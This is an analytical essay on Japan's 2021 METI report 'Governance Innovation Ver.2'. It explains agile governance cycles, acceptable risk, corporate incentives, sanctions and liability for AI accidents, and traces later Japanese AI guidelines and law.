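# Japan's "Governance Innovation Ver.2" (2021): its model of agile governance

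## What the report is and why it rejects fixed rules

*Governance Innovation Ver.2: A Guide to Designing and Implementing Agile Governance* is a policy report published on 30 July 2021 by a study group under Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). It addresses how a society should control the risks of artificial intelligence and connected systems when these change faster than legislation. The study group proposes "agile governance", a cycle in which governments, companies and individuals keep re-examining conditions, goals and systems instead of settling the rules in advance. The word "agile" comes from a style of software development that expects requirements to change, and the World Economic Forum had already used "agile governance" in the title of a 2018 white paper. The report is a proposal with no legal force, and its entry in the OECD's international database of AI policies,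 *Governance Innovation Ver. 2* (2025), classes it as non-binding.

METI set up the Study Group on New Governance Models in Society 5.0 in 2019. Noriyuki Yanagawa, an economist at the University of Tokyo, chaired it, and its members came from universities, law firms and companies such as NEC and Mercari. Hiroki Habuka, a METI official, was the lead author. The group's first report, published in July 2020, examined how rule-making, compliance, monitoring and enforcement would have to change. In the traditional model, a legislature writes detailed rules, regulators check on companies from time to time, and authorities and courts punish violations. The group argued that this model had suited a society that changed slowly, where people made all the decisions and most activity stayed inside national borders.

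The second report keeps that diagnosis and adds an account of the technology, a discussion of what governance is for, and the agile governance cycle. According to the minutes of the group's September 2021 meeting, METI's *Society5.0における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会 第14回 議事録* (2021), a Japanese draft was published in February 2021 and an English draft in March, followed by public comment and then the final text in both languages. A third report, on putting the model into practice, followed in August 2022, according to METI's *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION 報告書の概要* (2022).

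### Society 5.0 and cyber-physical systems

Society 5.0 is the Japanese government's name for a human-centred society that joins digital and physical space to support growth and solve social problems, such as an ageing population and rural depopulation. The number comes from a 2016 government science plan, which counted hunter-gatherer, agrarian, industrial and information societies as the first four. METI's study group says that moving paper forms, personal seals and face-to-face appointments online only completes Society 4.0, and that Society 5.0 requires connecting all those systems and their data.

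The technical basis is the cyber-physical system, which collects data from the physical world, analyses it by computer and uses the results to act on that world. In automated driving, for example, cameras and sensors collect data about the road, software interprets it, and the car steers or brakes without waiting for a person. If the car belongs to a combined transport service, it also depends on systems that identify passengers, match them to vehicles and take payment, and a different company may run each one.

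The study group describes such systems by six characteristics:

- **Digitalization:** devices and sensors gather detailed data cheaply, on a large scale and in real time.
- **Analytics:** AI and other algorithms draw conclusions from the data.
- **Actuation:** machines act on those conclusions, as the car does when it brakes.
- **Interoperability:** systems from several providers connect and behave as one larger system.
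- **Augmentation:** services spread across borders and industries, which extends the reach of giant platforms and also of single individuals.
- **Adaptability:** a system's role changes with its surroundings. The group imagines a virtual currency for buying items inside one app, which gains links to other services until it works almost like legal tender.

For analytics, METI's study group focuses on AI, which it defines as systems that use deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses many stacked layers of functions to learn from data how inputs relate to outputs. This definition is narrower than ordinary usage, and a Cabinet Office council had declined to define AI strictly in 2019. The study group gives two reasons for its choice. Deep learning can express complex relationships that simpler methods miss, which makes it the key to Society 5.0. It is also hard to predict and explain,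 so it creates governance problems that earlier software did not.

A comparison in the report illustrates the second reason. A simple model might forecast a shop's drink sales as y = ax₁ + bx₂ + cx₃ + dx₄, where the four x's stand for weather, temperature, humidity and day of the week. Anyone can see from b how much a warmer day adds to sales. But a deep network may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and a person looking at them cannot tell which features of the input produced a given output. Because the group defined AI narrowly, partly by the trait that makes advance rules difficult, its conclusions about AI do not automatically extend to simple scoring formulas or hand-written decision software, for which an advance rule may work well.

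The report rejects fixed rules for three main reasons. First, conditions keep changing. An algorithm that goes on learning changes after its release, as do the systems around it, so a test at launch cannot show whether the product will be safe a year later. Second, results are hard to predict, partly because deep networks are opaque and partly because systems that work properly on their own can fail in combination or amplify a small interruption elsewhere. Third, responsibility is hard to assign, since investigators may be unable to tell whether the fault lay in the algorithm, the data or another company's component. Habuka presented the draft to the Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA) in February 2021, and JDLA's *Study Group ‘AI governance and its Evaluation’ Report on the Session #9* (2021) concludes that no one can take risks when it is unclear who would answer for a problem.

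Automated driving had already run into this problem when the group wrote. A 2020 revision of Japan's Road Traffic Act had allowed "level 3" cars on public roads. These cars drive themselves under set conditions but still need a person ready to take over. For higher levels of automation, countries had not yet agreed whether a computer system could count as the "driver", a word that existing law reserved for a person.

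### Acceptable risk

METI's study group defines governance as the design and operation, by stakeholders, of technical, organisational and social systems that keep the risks of cyber-physical systems at a level acceptable to stakeholders while maximising the benefits. Governance in this sense extends well beyond what governments do and includes encryption, companies' internal controls, markets and social norms as well as laws. A stakeholder is anyone whom a system affects, directly or indirectly. For an automated car, stakeholders include the passenger, the manufacturer, the regulator and a pedestrian who crosses in front of it.

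The group defines risk as the likelihood of harm multiplied by its extent. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1 million yen therefore equals a one-in-100,000 chance of losing 100 million yen, since both come to 1,000 yen. People may still accept one and refuse the other, and the group does not judge acceptability by this figure alone. It considers a risk acceptable when the risk is justified both in procedure (disclosure, consent, discussion with those who bear it) and in substance (the risk is minor, the benefits outweigh it, or victims will receive compensation).

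Acting legally is not enough to build consensus. In 2019 IBM released a data set of a million faces that drew on photographs from the website Flickr. In response to complaints, IBM said it had used only images under permissive copyright licences, but some Flickr users objected that they had never agreed to such a use. "Governance Innovation Ver.2" treats the dispute as a failure to build consensus.

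"Governance Innovation Ver.2" argues against aiming for zero risk because nobody can remove every risk from systems whose behaviour is so hard to foresee, and companies that insist on doing so cannot innovate. Insisting on zero risk can also prevent safety gains, since machines can take over dangerous inspection work and reduce accidents caused by human error. For example, a rule that kept automated cars off the road until they never crashed would allow crashes caused by human drivers to continue.

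The report defines risk as likelihood multiplied by harm, which fits poorly with its case against fixed rules. The definition requires an estimate of likelihood, but the case against fixed rules rests on outcomes that are hard to forecast. When discussing liability for AI accidents, the report does separate calculable risks from uncertainties that nobody can calculate, but its general definition doesn't cover those uncertainties.

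### What governance is for

If parties work towards shared goals instead of following detailed rules, the goals matter a great deal. METI's study group arranges them by how abstract and how settled they are.

| Level | Contents | How far people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimate goals | Happiness and liberty | Widely shared, but very abstract |
| Core values | Human rights such as privacy, free expression, safety and freedom of movement; supports for growth such as fair trading, data protection and free choice of work | Agreed in importance, open in interpretation |
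| Fundamental institutions | Participatory democracy, shared digital infrastructure, public services | Agreed in importance, open in interpretation |
| Practical goals | The specific aims that each party sets | Often in dispute |

Environmental sustainability is alongside the two middle levels. The meaning of a value can expand over time. Freedom of movement used to mean that nobody may stop a person from travelling, but the group extends it to meeting others remotely through technology, and speaks of a "freedom not to move". Goals can also conflict with each other. For example, making a system that handles personal data more transparent will generally put privacy at greater risk. According to METI's minutes of the September 2021 meeting, a member reported that business readers used the word "goal" in another sense and would have preferred "purpose".

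The most ambitious change is to the meaning of liberty, which traditional thinking about governance has treated mainly as freedom from outside interference, or negative liberty. The study group considers this insufficient because living outside the influence of technology is becoming unrealistic, and because some influence helps people. It argues that liberty should also mean being able to choose, according to one's own values, which technological influences to live under in the pursuit of happiness. This new sense adds to the old one. A summary chart in the English text uses the word "shift", but in the corresponding chart in the Japanese draft, METI (2021), liberty "includes" this ability to choose.

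The value of such liberty depends on the choices people really have, and "Governance Innovation Ver.2" itself provides much of the evidence that these are limited. It observes that few people read terms of use, that users of essential platforms may have no real option but to consent, and that control tends to concentrate in a few companies. The pedestrian in front of the automated car made no choice. That person could have liberty in the new sense only through a say in how the system works, or whether it runs on that street, and the report does make participation in design one of its principles.

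Placing happiness and liberty at the top also addresses a suspicion among some readers that a series about "governance innovation" from an industry ministry would put innovation first. One person who commented on the draft of METI's *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION Ver.3* (2022) objected that innovation is only a means to a human-centred society. METI agreed and replied that the ultimate goals were people's happiness and liberty. This stated order of priority gives little help when a particular product is expected to bring growth but reduce privacy, because both belong to the middle levels and the group does not rank one above the other.

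### The argument and its gaps

With these pieces in place, the case against fixed rules runs roughly as follows:

1. Fixed rules work when lawmakers can tell in advance which conduct will bring the result they want, regulators can observe that conduct, and courts can hold someone responsible for violations.
2. In a society that runs on cyber-physical systems, conditions keep changing, results are hard to predict and responsibility is hard to assign.
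3. The goals of governance also change as technology and society change.
4. Governance should therefore fix neither procedures nor goals in advance. Many parties, with companies in a central role, should keep revising both.

The case for revisable rules is good. Approval systems for medical devices assume that a product's performance is fixed, which makes it difficult to update medical software properly once it is in use. In a background study for the group's work, METI describes a "governance gap" in which old law may obstruct useful work with data, or regulators may lack the means to protect people in digital space. Hiroshi Nakagawa, a computer scientist who later joined the study group, analyzed the February draft and judged that agile governance was more flexible than rule-based governance and responded better to actual conditions.

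But the report somewhat exaggerates how fixed rules are. Japan tightened its drone rules after a drone landed on the prime minister's office in 2015, and it changed its traffic law for automated cars in 2020. The report itself cites a Thomson Reuters count of 56,624 changes to laws and regulations worldwide in 2019, or 217 every business day. The group needs to show that legislatures and regulators revise rules too slowly or in the wrong way, but it offers plausible cases and no measurement. Some of its cases are not about rules. The Tokyo Stock Exchange lost a day of trading in 2020 because hardware failed, and faster rule-making would not obviously have prevented that.

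Unpredictability can also support the opposite policy. If nobody can predict how a system will behave, a cautious regulator might demand proof of safety before release, or ban some uses outright. The group has to reply that society would lose benefits through such delays and bans, and the strength of that argument will differ between a shopping recommendation and a power plant.

METI's study group favors goal-based regulation, in which the law states the result and leaves the method to the company. Rapid change alone doesn't justify this approach, because a regulator with enough staff and data could revise detailed rules every few months. The real support is the group's separate premise that companies hold most of the information about how their systems work and that outsiders find those systems hard to monitor. But an authority that knows too little about a system to write rules for it may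 also know too little to check whether the company has met its goal, and the company has an interest in reporting that it has.

The claim that goals must change is the weakest part of the group's argument as worded. Cars may change completely while the goal of not killing pedestrians stays the same. The group concedes in passing that new conditions do not always call for new goals, and it expects happiness and liberty to endure. Its evidence supports a narrower claim, that practical goals and the interpretation of core values need review from time to time. The virtual currency is the best example, since security that was adequate for buying items in a game is not adequate once the currency is close to money.

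Constant revision also has drawbacks. According to METI's minutes of the September 2021 meeting, a member who works on the security of vehicles and aircraft warned that frequent changes could leave engineers and ordinary people struggling just to keep up, and so draw them away from the happiness the changes were meant to serve. If goals can be moved, a company that misses a safety target may also find it easier to declare the target out of date than to repair the product, so someone outside the company has to judge whether conditions have really changed.

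## How the governance cycle works

The study group proposes replacing fixed rules with a cycle of six steps that an organisation repeats for as long as its system runs. METI calls the party that runs the cycle the "governing actor". This is usually the company behind a product or service, but a ministry or non-profit can follow the same steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
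| 1. Analysis of conditions and risks | News of changes in technology, markets, laws and physical surroundings | A current picture of the risks |
| 2. Goal setting | That picture, and the values at stake | Benefits to provide and levels of risk to stay within |
| 3. System design | The goals | Technology, organisation and internal rules |
| 4. Implementation | The design | A running system, monitoring data, and disclosure to the people it may affect |
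| 5. Evaluation | The goals, the monitoring data and stakeholders' feedback | A finding that the system meets its goals, or a decision to redesign it |
| 6. Re-analysis of conditions and risks | News of changes since the first analysis | A decision to keep the goals or revise them |

The "system" in step three includes technology, but also such things as a complaints department and a rule about which staff may see customer data. In step four, the actor monitors the system, partly with real-time data, and discloses its goals, design, risks, operating arrangements, results and remedies.

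After implementation, the cycle divides into two loops. In the inner loop, the actor compares results with the goals and, if the results fall short, changes the system but not the goals. In the outer loop, the actor examines conditions outside the system and may change the goals even if the system is meeting all of them. The loops therefore need different information. A company that reads its own monitoring data well can still miss a change in the law or in how customers use its product.

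### Six principles for design

METI's study group sets six principles that every design must respect:

1. Transparency and accountability: the provider explains clearly how the system affects people, with videos or simulations if these help, and does not rely on long terms of service or fragments of source code.
2. Adequate options: people can choose among services of suitable quality. Where only one provider exists, it offers choices within the service or gives users more say in the design.
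3. Participation: a range of stakeholders takes part when design begins and again when problems occur.
4. Inclusiveness: people who are unfamiliar with digital technology can use the system and recognise its risks.
5. Allocation of responsibility: administrative, criminal and civil liability gives providers a reason to follow the other principles, and victims receive proper compensation even when nobody could have predicted the harm.
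6. Remedies: people can complain to the provider, turn to a neutral mediator or use an online procedure, as well as go to court.

A company cannot deliver all of this alone, because legislatures and courts decide who is liable, and a choice of services depends on competition. The principles stay fixed while everything else in the cycle changes. They include participation and remedies, which are procedural requirements, even though the group rejects procedures that are settled in advance. This exception is sensible because if a company could remove the public's right to take part, outsiders would have no way to object to its next revision.

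### Plan-Do-Check-Act and agile development

Much of this cycle resembles Plan-Do-Check-Act (PDCA), a common method for improving business processes. In a column, METI's study group matches "plan" to system design, "do" to operation, "check" to evaluation and "act" to improvement. PDCA is thus the inner loop, to which agile governance adds the outer loop and a duty to account to people outside the organisation.

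The outer loop is less new than the column implies. METI's third report, *Agile Governance Update* (2022), notes that ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, already requires organisations to consider outside changes when they review their arrangements, and to update their security objectives. A company that properly follows the standard runs something close to both loops. Public accountability is the larger addition, because a company can complete a PDCA cycle without telling anyone outside.

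In agile software development, programmers analyse, design, build and test in short rounds, usually of a week to a month. The study group also favours flexibility and the involvement of several parties. However, it expects governance cycles to generally take longer and to involve governments, communities and individuals as well as customers, because the aims of governance include human rights and sustainability.

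Another difference, which the column leaves out, is that the customer in a software project can usually say whether the latest version is acceptable, whereas the stakeholders of an automated car may disagree, and none of them can accept the result on behalf of the rest.

### An online platform in the inner loop

The most detailed example in the 2021 report is a platform that connects businesses with consumers. METI's study group sets six goals for the platform and matches each to technical and organisational measures.

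| Goal | Technical measure | Organisational measure |
|---|---|---|
| Match buyers and sellers well | AI analyses the data | Staff analyse user feedback daily |
| Fair competition between businesses | Ranking algorithms designed for fairness | Disclosure of the main factors behind rankings |
| Fair terms between platform and businesses | The platform shares some of its data with businesses | Disclosure of key terms, with reasons |
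| Consumer privacy | Privacy protection built in from the planning stage | A chief privacy officer |
| Consumer protection | Automatic monitoring for illegal or inappropriate listings | An online complaints desk |
| Speedy and fair dispute resolution | AI suggests settlements | A dispute policy and procedures |

Suppose the platform misses the last goal, which is to settle 90% of disputes within 14 days. In the first three months, it settles only 60% in that time. (The figures here and in the currency example below are invented.) The study group expects a company in this position to check the facts, find the root cause, act to prevent a repeat and report to the relevant authority. The company finds that the AI's suggestions work well for late deliveries, but buyers and sellers reject most of its suggestions in disputes over damaged goods, and those cases then wait for a small team of staff.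 So it sends damage claims directly to a person, hires more staff and gives sellers five days to reply. The company keeps the same goal and measures again three months later.

The choice of measure matters as much as the cycle. The goal was "speedy and fair", but the 14-day target covers only speed. The company could reach 90% by rejecting every difficult claim on day 13. It also needs a measure of fairness, such as how often a neutral mediator overturns its decisions.

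The company could also extend the target to 30 days and call this a review of goals, even though nothing outside the system has changed. Disclosure gives some protection against this, because a company that has published a 14-day target has to abandon it publicly.

### An in-app currency in the outer loop

If the same platform issues a virtual currency that comes to work like money, governing it requires the outer loop.

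At first, customers can spend the currency only on items in the app. The platform's goal is to lose no more than 0.1% of balances to fraud each year. Customers hold 50 million yen in total, so the goal allows annual losses of 50,000 yen. Then other services begin to accept the currency, people start keeping part of their wages in it, and balances reach 50 billion yen. The same goal now allows annual losses of 50 million yen. The inner loop does not flag the larger losses, because the platform is still meeting its goal.

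Re-analysis should show that outside shops have become stakeholders, that financial rules may now apply, and that a one-day failure of the app could leave people unable to buy food. The platform might add a goal that holders can exchange the currency for yen at any time, which would require it to keep reserves. It would also have to review its older goals. Purchase records used to show which game items a customer liked, but they now show much of that customer's daily life, so the original privacy measures are too weak. METI's study group adds that operators must make such changes while each system continues to run.

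The example does not show when the platform should have acted. The currency spread one service at a time, and the study group does not say at what point an in-game item becomes money.

### What members found missing

Members of the study group raised this problem on 1 September 2021, a month after publication. METI's minutes, which don't name the speakers, record a remark that the double loop grew out of an idea from the DEOS (Dependability Engineering for Open Systems) association. The cycle therefore has roots in engineering work on keeping complex systems reliable.

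The discussion then turned to how an organisation would notice that conditions had changed, which must happen before the outer loop can begin. The model did not explain this. According to the minutes, a system's designers often know beforehand which events would force them to alter it. The suggested remedy was a tool such as the DEOS association's D-Case, which engineers use to set out the argument and evidence that a system is dependable. With such a tool, the currency's designers could have recorded the assumption that customers would spend it only inside the app. The first contract with an outside shop would have broken that assumption and prompted a re-analysis, long before balances reached 50 billion yen.

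This is a good answer for changes that designers can list, but it helps less with unexpected changes, and the group's case against fixed rules depends heavily on those.

The cycle assumes an actor in charge, which creates a further difficulty when systems connect to one another. METI's minutes include the question of who should respond first if a new system joins existing ones and makes the whole unsafe. In a combined transport service, for example, the payment company and the vehicle operator might each complete their own cycles correctly even though the danger lies in the connection between them. According to the minutes, it is also hard to rebuild a design from scratch after every change, so the original design has to be easy to alter.

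In 2022, METI partly addressed the worry that constant revision would exhaust engineers and the public. It said that widely shared values, such as those in Japan's Constitution, develop slowly through long deliberation, while the fast cycles apply to particular services, such as a system of autonomous drones. This should reassure anyone who feared that basic rights would change every few months, but it offers little to engineers, who work on the services where the cycle runs fastest.

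Agile governance requires close monitoring of what happens to people, which will involve collecting some personal data, and this raised a legal and ethical problem about consent. Organisations in Japan have mostly obtained consent by first stating a specific purpose, but in a cycle that involves revising goals, the uses of data will change too. For example, the platform might collect messages to settle disputes and later want to search them for currency fraud. Asking for consent again each time would slow the cycle, but if the platform asked once for consent to any future use, people could not know what they were agreeing to. According to METI's minutes, the member who raised this problem concluded that the public would have to accept possible changes of use, and would need grounds to believe that the governance was working. Consent would therefore depend on trust in the cycle, which companies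 and governments would first have to earn.

The minutes also record a fear of "agile governance wash", in which companies advertise the approach without practising it, as some do with environmental commitments. The proposed remedy was a standard for judging what counts as agile governance. Without one, an organisation could claim to practise it simply because it holds an annual review.

### The 2022 revision

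*Agile Governance Update* moved goal setting to the start of the cycle. The analysis of conditions, which was the first step in the 2021 cycle, is now done in preparation for goal setting and again as the last step. METI also added a step between goal setting and detailed design, in which the parties decide which risks companies should manage, which points the law should cover and where to build shared infrastructure. The 2021 report had treated this separately as "governance of governance". The new step matters more than the new order because, according to a footnote, people will often move back and forth between steps in practice.

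The revision divides goal setting into three tasks: identifying the stakeholders, working out how the innovation affects each of them, and finding the best balance between those effects. For evaluation, the parties first agree what people need to be able to trust and how strong the assurance should be, from a company's own declaration to a third-party assessment. They then choose criteria that properly reflect the goals, which the platform's 14-day target failed to do.

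METI also proposed a shared store of data on accidents and near misses. Insurers could collect the data from the companies they cover, or a certification body could make sharing it a condition of certification. This would partly solve the problem of noticing change, because pooled data may reveal patterns that a single company cannot see. On re-analysis, the revision says only that actors should return to their goals periodically or when conditions require, and that they should share news of changes promptly.

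### Guidelines for companies that use AI

At the September 2021 meeting, METI presented as related work its new governance guidelines for putting AI principles into practice. According to METI's minutes, an official, Chizuru Suga, warned there that agile governance could easily lead to a mass of guidelines that nobody can enforce.

The main guidance today is the AI Guidelines for Business, which METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) first issued in April 2024. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) describes the guidelines as a "living document" that the ministries keep updating. They published version 1.2 on 31 March 2026, and it was still the newest in August, according to One Asia Lawyers' *グローバルビジネスと人権* (2026).

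The latest revision of the guidelines shows how a company could carry out the early steps of the cycle. According to MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), new risks were emerging with the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. Expert members therefore suggested naming the specific risks each type of business should address and giving examples of countermeasures. A small firm could start its risk analysis from such a list and take its first design measures from the examples. The members also worried about the guidelines' growing length, since local governments and small businesses that are new to AI governance have to use them too. According to Oh-Ebashi, the ministries have been considering a user guide and a chatbot to help.

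The ministries were in effect running an outer loop on their own document, with expert opinion and a survey of businesses as inputs. MIC's *令和７年度 今後の活動スケジュール* (2026) shows a consultation in the second half of October, further meetings between December and March, and a single update at the end of the financial year, with no interim changes. Yearly updates are slow relative to the development of AI agents, but they let companies know when to expect changes, which partly addresses the complaint about constant revision.

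### Evidence from practice

METI's study group ended the 2021 report by describing the report itself as part of the governance cycle. The chapters on technology, goals and agile governance corresponded to the analysis, goal-setting and design stages, respectively, and implementation and evaluation were the next steps. In September 2021, members complained that the group's roadmap followed a "waterfall" pattern, in which one stage ends before the next begins, and that half a year was too long to spend writing it.

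At that meeting, members also said companies were asking how the model would benefit them in practice. Several members wanted success stories, and one suggested creating some if none existed. Another was preparing a small trial with companies and local governments.

METI commissioned Mizuho Research & Technologies to survey practice cases and analyse the difficulties of agile governance. The resulting report, *令和３年度産業経済研究委託事業（アジャイル・ガバナンスの実践事例調査）調査報告書* (2022), reviewed published literature on about eight cases. Such a review can show where organisations have tried the approach and what obstacles they describe, but not whether they controlled risks better than organisations that did not try it. The firm was also not a detached observer, because under the same contract it ran the study group's meetings and handled translation and design for the draft of the group's third report.

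METI cites studies that found a positive correlation between fuller disclosure and corporate value. These studies cover only disclosure, which is one part of the cycle, and successful companies may be more willing to disclose. To measure the effect of the whole cycle, researchers would need records of harm from before and after an organisation adopted it, or a comparison with similar organisations that did not. The 2021 report contains neither, and a literature review of eight cases could not provide them.

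## What companies must do and what would make them do it

Companies have the central role in agile governance because they build and run the systems and hold most of the information about them. METI's study group therefore thinks companies can monitor themselves more effectively than governments can monitor digital, cross-border businesses from outside. It calls this "horizontal" control, or co-regulation, in contrast to "vertical" control, in which the state supervises and companies obey.

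According to JDLA's *Study Group ‘AI governance and its Evaluation’ Report on the Session #6* (2022), the group's chair, Noriyuki Yanagawa, said in a February 2022 talk that legislators should draw on private-sector knowledge. But he warned that a law built on one company's rules or information could create a monopoly.

### Duties at each step

The company itself carries out each step of the governance cycle: it sets the goals, designs the system, monitors the results, corrects problems and reports them to the supervising authority. It also continually reviews its compliance programme, the internal rules, training and checks that keep staff within the law. At every stage it explains its work to stakeholders, but it may withhold trade secrets.

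METI's study group wrote mainly with listed companies in mind. It would not require small and medium-sized firms to set up the same governance systems, but it would expect them to manage risk in proportion to their size and the dangers they face. The group does not say whether size or danger should prevail when the two conflict, as with a ten-person firm whose braking software could kill people if it failed.

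Real-time monitoring is difficult even for large companies. The group observes that departments in many Japanese companies use separate IT systems, so heavily customised to each department's needs that they have become impossible to see into. Such a company cannot combine its data quickly enough to tell whether it is meeting its goals. The group recommends standardising data and rethinking how systems connect. The difficulty weakens the argument for putting companies at the centre, since a company that cannot assemble its own data may know little more than the regulator.

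Staff can obstruct the process too. According to METI's minutes of the September 2021 meeting, a member had heard that many legal departments tell managers only that a risk exists, which gives managers no basis for deciding whether to accept it.

### "Comply and explain"

Under Japan's Corporate Governance Code, listed companies "comply or explain", which means they follow each principle or say why they do not. METI's study group wants companies to "comply and explain", by meeting their goals and showing stakeholders how they do so. It reasons that outsiders cannot otherwise tell what goals a system serves or how the company controls the risks.

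The older "comply or explain" formula has a known weakness. METI's *Agile Governance Update* cites survey results from 2018 in which half the responding companies said they were considering complying as far as possible rather than explaining. Another 28% said they complied only formally and had not yet put some measures into practice. Companies apparently saw explaining as an admission of failure, so they complied formally instead.

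Requiring companies to both comply and explain would remove that way out, but a company could still do both only on paper. It would also set many of its own goals above the legal minimum, and may choose easy ones. According to METI's minutes, by September 2021 a member was already seeing more doubtful cases in which companies made announcements and did not follow them up. The member suggested publishing a collection of failures and ways to overcome them.

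The government has not consistently adopted the new formula. A draft Cabinet Office code on generative AI and intellectual property uses "comply or explain", according to the law firm Miyake's *生成AI知財プリンシプル・コード* (2026). The draft carries no penalties, but the Cabinet Office would publish a list of companies that accept the code. The draft also limits empty explanations. For example, a company that says it has no system for answering enquiries must also say when it will have one.

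### Disclosure, sanctions and guidelines

METI's study group doubts that persuasion alone will make companies do all this, so it proposes four reforms to their incentives. One would improve disclosure rules and the criteria institutional investors use to rate companies, so that markets reward good governance. Japan was already expanding disclosure on other subjects. METI notes that under the Corporate Governance Code, as revised in June 2021, listed companies should disclose their work on sustainability and their investment in staff and intellectual property.

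Investors mostly care about harm that will cost the company money. If an automated car injures a pedestrian and the manufacturer pays nothing, a careful investor has little reason to value the manufacturer's shares any lower. Disclosure therefore puts little pressure on companies unless the other reforms make them pay for the harm they cause.

The group also wants sanctions that companies would see as a real threat. Its suggestions include:

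- fines calculated from turnover
- changes to the rules under which a company and an individual offender are both punishable
- certificates that a company needs for certain operations and loses if convicted

The authorities would waive or greatly reduce sanctions for a company that detects a problem itself, reports it voluntarily, cooperates with investigators and takes effective steps to keep it from happening again. In some areas, whistleblowers would receive money. The United States already pays people whose information leads to sanctions for certain violations.

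The parts depend on each other, as an invented example shows. A company with a turnover of 500 billion yen discovers that it has broken the law. The fine is 2% of turnover, or 10 billion yen, but falls to 2 billion if the company reports itself. If the authorities have a 10% chance of finding out on their own, silence costs 1 billion yen on average, which is less than the reduced fine, so the company stays silent. If rewards for whistleblowers raise that chance to 30%, silence costs 3 billion on average and reporting becomes cheaper. Waiving the fine entirely for companies that report themselves would also encourage reporting, but it would give them less reason to obey the law.

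The group prefers to handle individual cases through deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs). A prosecutor suspends a case while the company meets agreed conditions, such as cooperating with the investigation and reforming its internal controls. The prosecutor drops the case if the company keeps the agreement and resumes the prosecution if it doesn't. This suits a model that values improvement over punishment. But prosecutors and companies negotiate DPAs largely in private, and a large company with good lawyers may get better terms.

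The proposal for guidelines partly addresses that concern. Companies need to know what kind of compliance programme will earn leniency, so the group wants the authorities to publish criteria for judging programmes, along with guidance on prosecutors' discretion and on sentencing. It rejects a single template because companies differ so much. The group concedes that binding law and judicial scrutiny are harder to rely on when goals change quickly, and it asks supervisors to state more actively than before what conduct they expect and who is accountable.

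### Who pays for accidents

The liability proposal extends the argument against aiming for zero risk. Because AI behaves statistically, automated cars will cause some crashes however careful the manufacturer is. METI's study group therefore argues that using the law to look for fault behind every crash will strike a poor balance between safety and innovation.

For risks that a company can calculate, the group favours strict liability, under which the provider compensates the victim even if it was not at fault and its product was not defective. This would go further than Japan's Product Liability Act, which requires a defect, though not fault, and does not cover intangibles such as data and algorithms.

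Suppose, again with invented figures, that an automated taxi company sells 100,000 rides a year and expects two accidents, each costing 50 million yen in compensation. It adds 1,000 yen to each fare to cover the total of 100 million yen. If better sensors would prevent one accident and cost 30 million yen, the company buys them, and its accident and sensor costs fall to 800 yen per ride. If the sensors cost 70 million yen, the company would not buy them, because the total would rise to 1,200 yen per ride. The group expects the market to balance innovation and risk in this way. But if courts set compensation too low for the injuries, companies will spend too little on safety.

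A negligence rule would let the company avoid paying by proving that it took care. The group objects that companies would overspend on qualifying for the exemption, while victims, who know less about the system, might recover nothing.

The calculation fails when nobody can work out the odds, a condition the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty. Suppose the taxis begin to exchange data with a new traffic-control system, and engineers cannot say whether the combination will cause no accidents or 200. The right surcharge could be anything from zero to 100,000 yen per ride, and past data cannot narrow the range because the combination is new. The company may set an arbitrary price or withdraw the service. The group cites a 2020 submission by Google, which has an interest in lighter liability, for the claim that strict liability without exceptions would discourage innovation in such cases.

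Where outcomes are uncertain, "Governance Innovation Ver.2" proposes conditional relief for companies. The authorities would not immediately hold a company liable for a bad outcome if it had properly accounted for what happened. They would waive sanctions if the company had committed itself to adequate precautions beforehand, reported the accident promptly, cooperated with investigators and improved its product and development process. Deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) are one way to arrange this. Victims would turn to insurance or public compensation, perhaps modelled on the relief for side effects of medicines, though the report accepts that insurance may not work where nobody can calculate the risk.

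METI's *Agile Governance Update* made the scheme harsher for companies that refuse to cooperate. It proposed strict criminal liability for accidents, with heavy fines and loss of certification for these companies. A company that cooperates would pay compensation after a foreseeable accident, and the case would close. If the accident was unforeseeable, prosecutors would defer the case in return for improvements, and a public fund would compensate victims instead of the company.

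The update also changed which events qualify for relief, from those whose odds a company cannot calculate to those that are unforeseeable. A hacker taking over a whole fleet of taxis is easy to foresee, but nobody can put a reliable probability on it. The company would therefore qualify for relief under the 2021 test but pay compensation under the later one.

METI's study group admits that the line is hard to draw and names two dangers in the early years. One is moral hazard, where companies take less care because they expect relief. The other is regulatory capture, where the industry gains undue influence over the officials who decide. The group says the line will become clearer as cases accumulate and the parties share what they learn.

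The reply is reasonable for accidents that recur. After several years of automated taxi rides, insurers will know roughly how often the cars hit cyclists, and that risk can then fall under strict liability. But the group itself argues that new combinations of systems will keep appearing, so some cases will always lack a history. The scheme also gives companies a reason not to estimate dangers, because a company that never estimates a danger can later call it incalculable. It would help to have companies share accident data and prove that no competent engineer could have estimated the risk, but the 2021 report does not make either a condition of relief.

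### Objections from members

The group's members discussed incentives again on 1 September 2021. METI's minutes record the fear of "agile governance washing" and companies' doubts about the practical benefits. According to the minutes, companies also complained that a serious discussion of risk was impossible because ministries and the public still thought in terms of hazards, asking whether a danger existed rather than how likely and how serious it was.

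One member argued that soft law would not be enough, and that binding law should provide certification, sanctions and a way to verify what companies do. This is the strongest objection, because it follows from the group's own view that companies need incentives. Another member suggested a law to promote governance reform, and METI's Chizuru Suga replied that the ministry would not hesitate to legislate if the discussions led there. One member was preparing a small trial that would borrow from American deferred prosecution agreements.

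Certification may attract few companies even when it offers a benefit. Plants that use connected sensors can time their maintenance better and shut down less often, but JDLA recorded in February 2022 that only one or two companies had gone through the smart-plant certification process. Participants in the discussion attributed this to companies' dislike of new things and habit of doing the minimum, and one suggestion was to offer better insurance as a reward. Audits have a similar problem. In *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) noted proposals to use audits to test whether agile governance is credible. Japan had no statutory AI audit at the time, and they listed companies' lack of incentive to undergo an audit among the obstacles.

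### Civil liability for AI in 2026

Japan's AI Act, which came fully into force in September 2025, lacks the heavy sanctions the study group wanted. According to One Asia Lawyers, only one of its 28 articles is in substance addressed to companies, and it has no penalties. In its basic plan of July 2026, the government does promise to review the system constantly, including the Act.

METI chose to clarify existing civil liability law. It convened a study group in August 2025, and in its slides for the first meeting it warned that companies might neglect governance because nobody knew how the government's AI guidelines affected liability. According to METI's summary of that meeting, the aim is to apply existing concepts, such as negligence and causation, to AI without changing them.

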